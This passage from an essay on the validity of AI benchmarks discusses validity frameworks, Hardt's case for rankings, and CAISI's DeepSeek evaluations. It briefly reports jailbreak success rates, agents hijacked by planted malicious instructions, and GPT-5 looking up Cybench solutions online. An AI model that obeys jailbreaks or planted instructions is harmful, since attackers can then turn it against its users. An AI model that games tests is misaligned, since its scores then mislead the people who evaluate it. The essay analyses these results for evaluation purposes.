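| The model answers graduate-level multiple-choice science questions accurately | The questions cover the subjects well, and the result holds on other tests of this kind |
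| Models with higher GPQA scores do better in PhD qualifying exams | The two scores rise and fall together across models |
| The model has a general ability to reason | Scores agree with other measures of reasoning, differ from measures of unrelated abilities, and fit a theory of how these abilities relate |

Salaudeen and colleagues criticise earlier work, including that of Wallach and colleagues, for focusing too narrowly on whether a test measures the concept it was built for. That focus may lead people to decide that a test that falls short supports no claims at all. But Olympiad scores that fail as a measure of reasoning may still predict textbook scores. The two groups' views are closer than this criticism suggests, and Angelina Wang is an author of both papers. Wallach and colleagues start with a concept and design a test for it. Salaudeen and colleagues also allow people to start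 with existing scores and ask what claims they support, which suits a buyer who had no part in designing the test.

In their view, a test can be useful for prediction even if nobody agrees on what it measures. But the prediction could stop working without warning. If developers begin to train heavily on olympiad problems, olympiad scores could rise while textbook scores stay the same. Someone who relies on prediction alone therefore has to keep checking whether the prediction holds for new models.

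A bigger problem is that readers drop the qualifications. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief by four of the same researchers, describes how companies test models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then claim "reasoning" or "understanding". It advises policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. A reader who asked these questions would notice the leap from scores of 3.9 and 3.6 to the claim that "A reasons better".

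### Trusting the order of the models

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks on different grounds in an essay, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He accepts most of the usual criticisms but points out that benchmarks drove progress for decades. According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked test data away. Instead they put it online and competed on it for years, and the rankings largely held up.

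Hardt's best evidence comes from image recognition. The ranking of popular models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, is mostly the same as their ranking on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but differed from it as much as possible in other ways. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The accuracy figures did not carry over between datasets. Hardt concludes that rankings, rather than scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

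That evidence concerns designs trained on the same data for a single task. Hardt says the stability does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks for language models. Another problem he identifies is that developers train their models on different data, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. He suggests training every model on the same task-specific examples before testing it. This would make the comparison of underlying ability fairer, but a buyer who plans to use the models as sold would still need to know how they perform without the extra training.

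Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another problem, because adding weak models can change the order at the top. Suppose models A and B are ranked by their average position across three tasks, and then two weak models, C and D, are added.

| Task | Order with A and B only | Order with C and D added |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Task 2 | A, B | A, B, D, C |
| Task 3 | B, A | B, C, D, A |
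| A's average position | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| B's average position | 1.67 | 1.67 |

B takes the lead even though neither model's answers have changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this, but it gives more weight to tasks where scores vary widely.

Hardt's position is hardest to defend when models rank close together. Zheng and Yang found that nearly tied models often swapped places when scored on a different half of the questions, and Anand estimated that one judge would misorder neighbouring models in a top ten almost half the time. For safety, there may be no single trustworthy ranking, since benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently.

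Statistical methods can use a few human labels to correct an LLM judge's scores. But Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction improves precision no more than doubling the number of human labels would. With 100 labelled answers, an evaluator could at most reach the precision that 200 would give without the correction, which would narrow the margin of error by about 30 per cent.

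Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports Hardt's view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. His argument works best for large gaps on a single task with a reliable answer key, and A's 0.3-point lead meets none of those conditions.

### How a government agency compares models

Official comparisons show how these positions work in practice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the American government. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

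NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. With a common jailbreaking technique (a way of phrasing a request to get round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

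A gap of 86 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is strong evidence that this technique works far better on DeepSeek's model. To show that the model is less secure in general, CAISI would need to test a range of attacks, because American developers may have trained their models to resist this one. The factor of 12 is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. It could mean 60 per cent against 5, or 1.2 per cent against 0.1, and a buyer might respond very differently to each.

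In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went much further. He said the report was clear that "American AI dominates" and that it showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", but CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company. Press coverage also went beyond the findings. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) described DeepSeek as slower than some American rivals, but speed is not among the key findings in NIST's summary.

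The developer Eric Hartford called the evaluation a "hit piece". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he argues that the evaluation is about control rather than security, and notes that it contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data in DeepSeek's models. That is a fair objection to the claim that the models spy on their users, but it does not rebut the hijacking result, because a model with no hidden code can still obey an attacker's instructions. Lutnick's language gives some reason to worry about political framing, but whether the measured gaps are real depends on the tests.

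CAISI's next major DeepSeek comparison guarded against several of the problems described earlier. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026), CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, used the developer's recommended settings, and controlled the agent software and computing budgets. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result to rule out faults in how it ran the model. It concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months.

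The table compares V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the models that it matched on DeepSeek's figures.

| Benchmark | Subject | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | V4 Pro's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) | −14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| PortBench | Software | 60% | 44% | −16 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 72% | 74% | +2 |
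| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 63% | 46% | −17 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 92% | 97% | +5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95% | 96% | +1 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 94% | 96% | +2 |

The three large gaps are all on benchmarks that DeepSeek's report left out. DeepSeek may have chosen tests that suited its model, or its training may have prepared the model for well-known public tests. V4 Pro may also be weaker at cyber tasks, some kinds of programming and abstract puzzles. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the benchmarks differ in subject as well as in familiarity.

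The size of V4 Pro's lag depends on how much each subject counts. It trails by an average of 7.7 points if the five subjects count equally, but by 4.8 if the nine benchmarks do, because the mathematics tests then have more influence. All the models in NIST's table scored at least 90 per cent on those tests, which left little room for differences. A buyer who needs only mathematics and science would see no lag.

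CAISI used item response theory to combine the results into one score per model, giving each subject equal weight. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of error just under 30 points. On this scale, if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 would solve it about three quarters of the time. V4 Pro and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini were only 51 points apart. The combined margin for that gap is about 54 points if the errors are independent, so CAISI's data don't clearly show a difference between them. These margins probably don't include uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks, and NIST gives no margin for the eight-month figure.

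It is therefore reasonable to claim that, on CAISI's tests, V4 Pro performs about as well as a leading American model released eight months earlier, but "Chinese AI is eight months behind" is a much broader claim. The distinction matters because politicians use these results. In June 2026, the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) cited the V4 Pro evaluation in a comparison with American models.

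CAISI has also published evidence that complicates its own comparisons. CAISI staff reviewed transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 cyber tasks, and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a task by looking up the solution online. They found one such case for OpenAI's o3 and none for the other nine models, including two from DeepSeek. The three cases would have added 7.5 points to GPT-5's score if it had made one attempt at each task, and less if it had made more. In a later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI warned against comparing the censorship scores directly with those in the DeepSeek report, because it had expanded the set of questions.

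### What each mistake would cost

A comparison can lead people to prefer model A when it is no better than model B (a false difference), or to treat the two as equal when A is better (a missed difference). Which mistake is worse depends on the decision being made.

Suppose a buyer must choose between A and B today, and both cost the same. If the models are equally good, choosing A does no harm, so the buyer doesn't need 95 per cent confidence that A is better. The interval that allowed for a different judge ran from −0.16 to 0.76. If all sizes of lead seemed equally likely beforehand, this implies about a 90 per cent chance that such judges would score A higher on average. Choosing A is sensible unless the buyer has reason to think the judge rewards something harmful, such as padding.

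The answer can change if the buyer already uses B. Suppose switching is worthwhile only if quality improves by more than 0.2 points. A gain of 0.3 would justify it, but if there is only an even chance that the judge's points reflect anything the buyer values, the expected gain is 0.15, and the buyer should keep B or run a small trial first. Price can matter more than either gain. On CAISI's benchmarks, V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini to 41 per cent more expensive, depending on the task.

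Publishers of rankings have to be more careful, because thousands of readers may act on the same mistake without knowing how uncertain the order is. Developers may also start to train their models for the test. Reporting a false difference could drive most users away from a good model, while missing a real one usually leaves readers to choose between the two models on price or their own trials. Publishers can avoid much of the harm by showing models such as A and B as tied, rather than first and second, when the data do not separate them.

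In safety decisions, one mistake is often much worse than the other. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model does 50 times as much harm as delaying a release. Delay is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2 per cent, so weak evidence of danger can be enough to act on. For the same reason, weak evidence of safety is not enough to remove a safeguard. If a model shows no dangerous behaviour in 100 independent tests, its true rate of dangerous behaviour could still be as high as 3 per cent.

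A failed attempt is also weaker evidence than a success. *Benchmarking Culture*, a machine learning researcher's summary of a conference talk, points out that claims that a method can't do something are fragile, because someone can change the set-up slightly and make it work. If A completes a dangerous task and B fails, the evaluator has good evidence that A can do it but much weaker evidence that B can't.

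It makes sense to act early on CAISI's hijacking result. A company that wants an agent to handle its email could avoid DeepSeek's model, or restrict what the agent can do, without waiting for a full validation study. If the difference turned out to be false, the company would have given up a little convenience or performance, whereas ignoring a real difference might let an attacker get its passwords. But withholding a model that helps people defend their computers or diagnose illness can also do harm, which has to be weighed against the risk of using it.

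### The cost of waiting

Validation has no natural end point. Salaudeen and colleagues note that psychologists are still trying to improve the validity of intelligence tests after more than a century of work. AI models change much faster. DeepSeek's figures compared V4 Pro with American models that were about two months old, so a validation study that took a year would probably finish after buyers had moved on.

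People still have to make decisions before the scoring criteria are validated. They rely on reputation, price and developers' own claims, which may be worse evidence than an imperfect independent test. Without CAISI's evaluation, the main public estimate of V4 Pro's lag would have been the two months implied by DeepSeek's figures. The Chinese company Z.ai published no figure for the cyber ability of its model GLM-5.2. CAISI's assessment found the model similar to Opus 4.6 and less capable than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Someone defending a network would be better off knowing that, even without proof that the benchmarks predict real attacks.

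Laws can also require a decision. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. Regulators who have to classify a model can't wait for researchers to agree on how to measure risk.

However, evaluators could cite urgency every time a new model arrives and never check the test. An evaluator who reports a provisional result can reduce this risk by dating it, listing the checks that are still missing, and releasing the models' answers so that others can do those checks. A study showing that a rubric predicts which answers clients accept would help with later comparisons too, although the evaluator would have to confirm that the rubric still predicts acceptance for the new models.

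### Three wordings of one claim

The evaluator in the invented example reported that A is the more capable model. Here are three more precise versions of that claim, from weakest to strongest.

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "On our 100 tasks, one LLM judge using our rubric gave A an average of 3.9 and B an average of 3.6." | Accurate records of the tasks, answers, scores, rubric, judge version and harness |
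| "Clients are more likely to accept A's answers than B's for work of this kind." | Decisions by real clients who don't know which model wrote each answer, on a fair sample of the work |
| "A reasons better than B." | A definition of reasoning, tasks that cover it, and evidence that the lead does not come from the judge, the scoring rule, the harness or another ability |

The evaluator can publish the first version now. They need the paired interval to extend it to other tasks of this kind, and scores from several judges to extend it to other judges.

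The second version of the claim doesn't require a theory of reasoning, and the randomised trial on real jobs described earlier could provide evidence for it. A buyer may find it more useful than the third version because it concerns the work they are paying for.

The third version needs the most evidence, and no single study is likely to supply it. The evaluator would have to show, for example, that A's lead survives when presentation no longer earns marks, and in the invented breakdown of the rubric it did not. The first version would still be true in that case, but it could mislead readers if it appeared under the heading "Reasoning test results". A neutral heading, such as "Scores on 100 open-ended tasks", avoids implying the third version. The limits belong in the same sentence as the numbers, because a reader who quotes the result will probably leave out a footnote.
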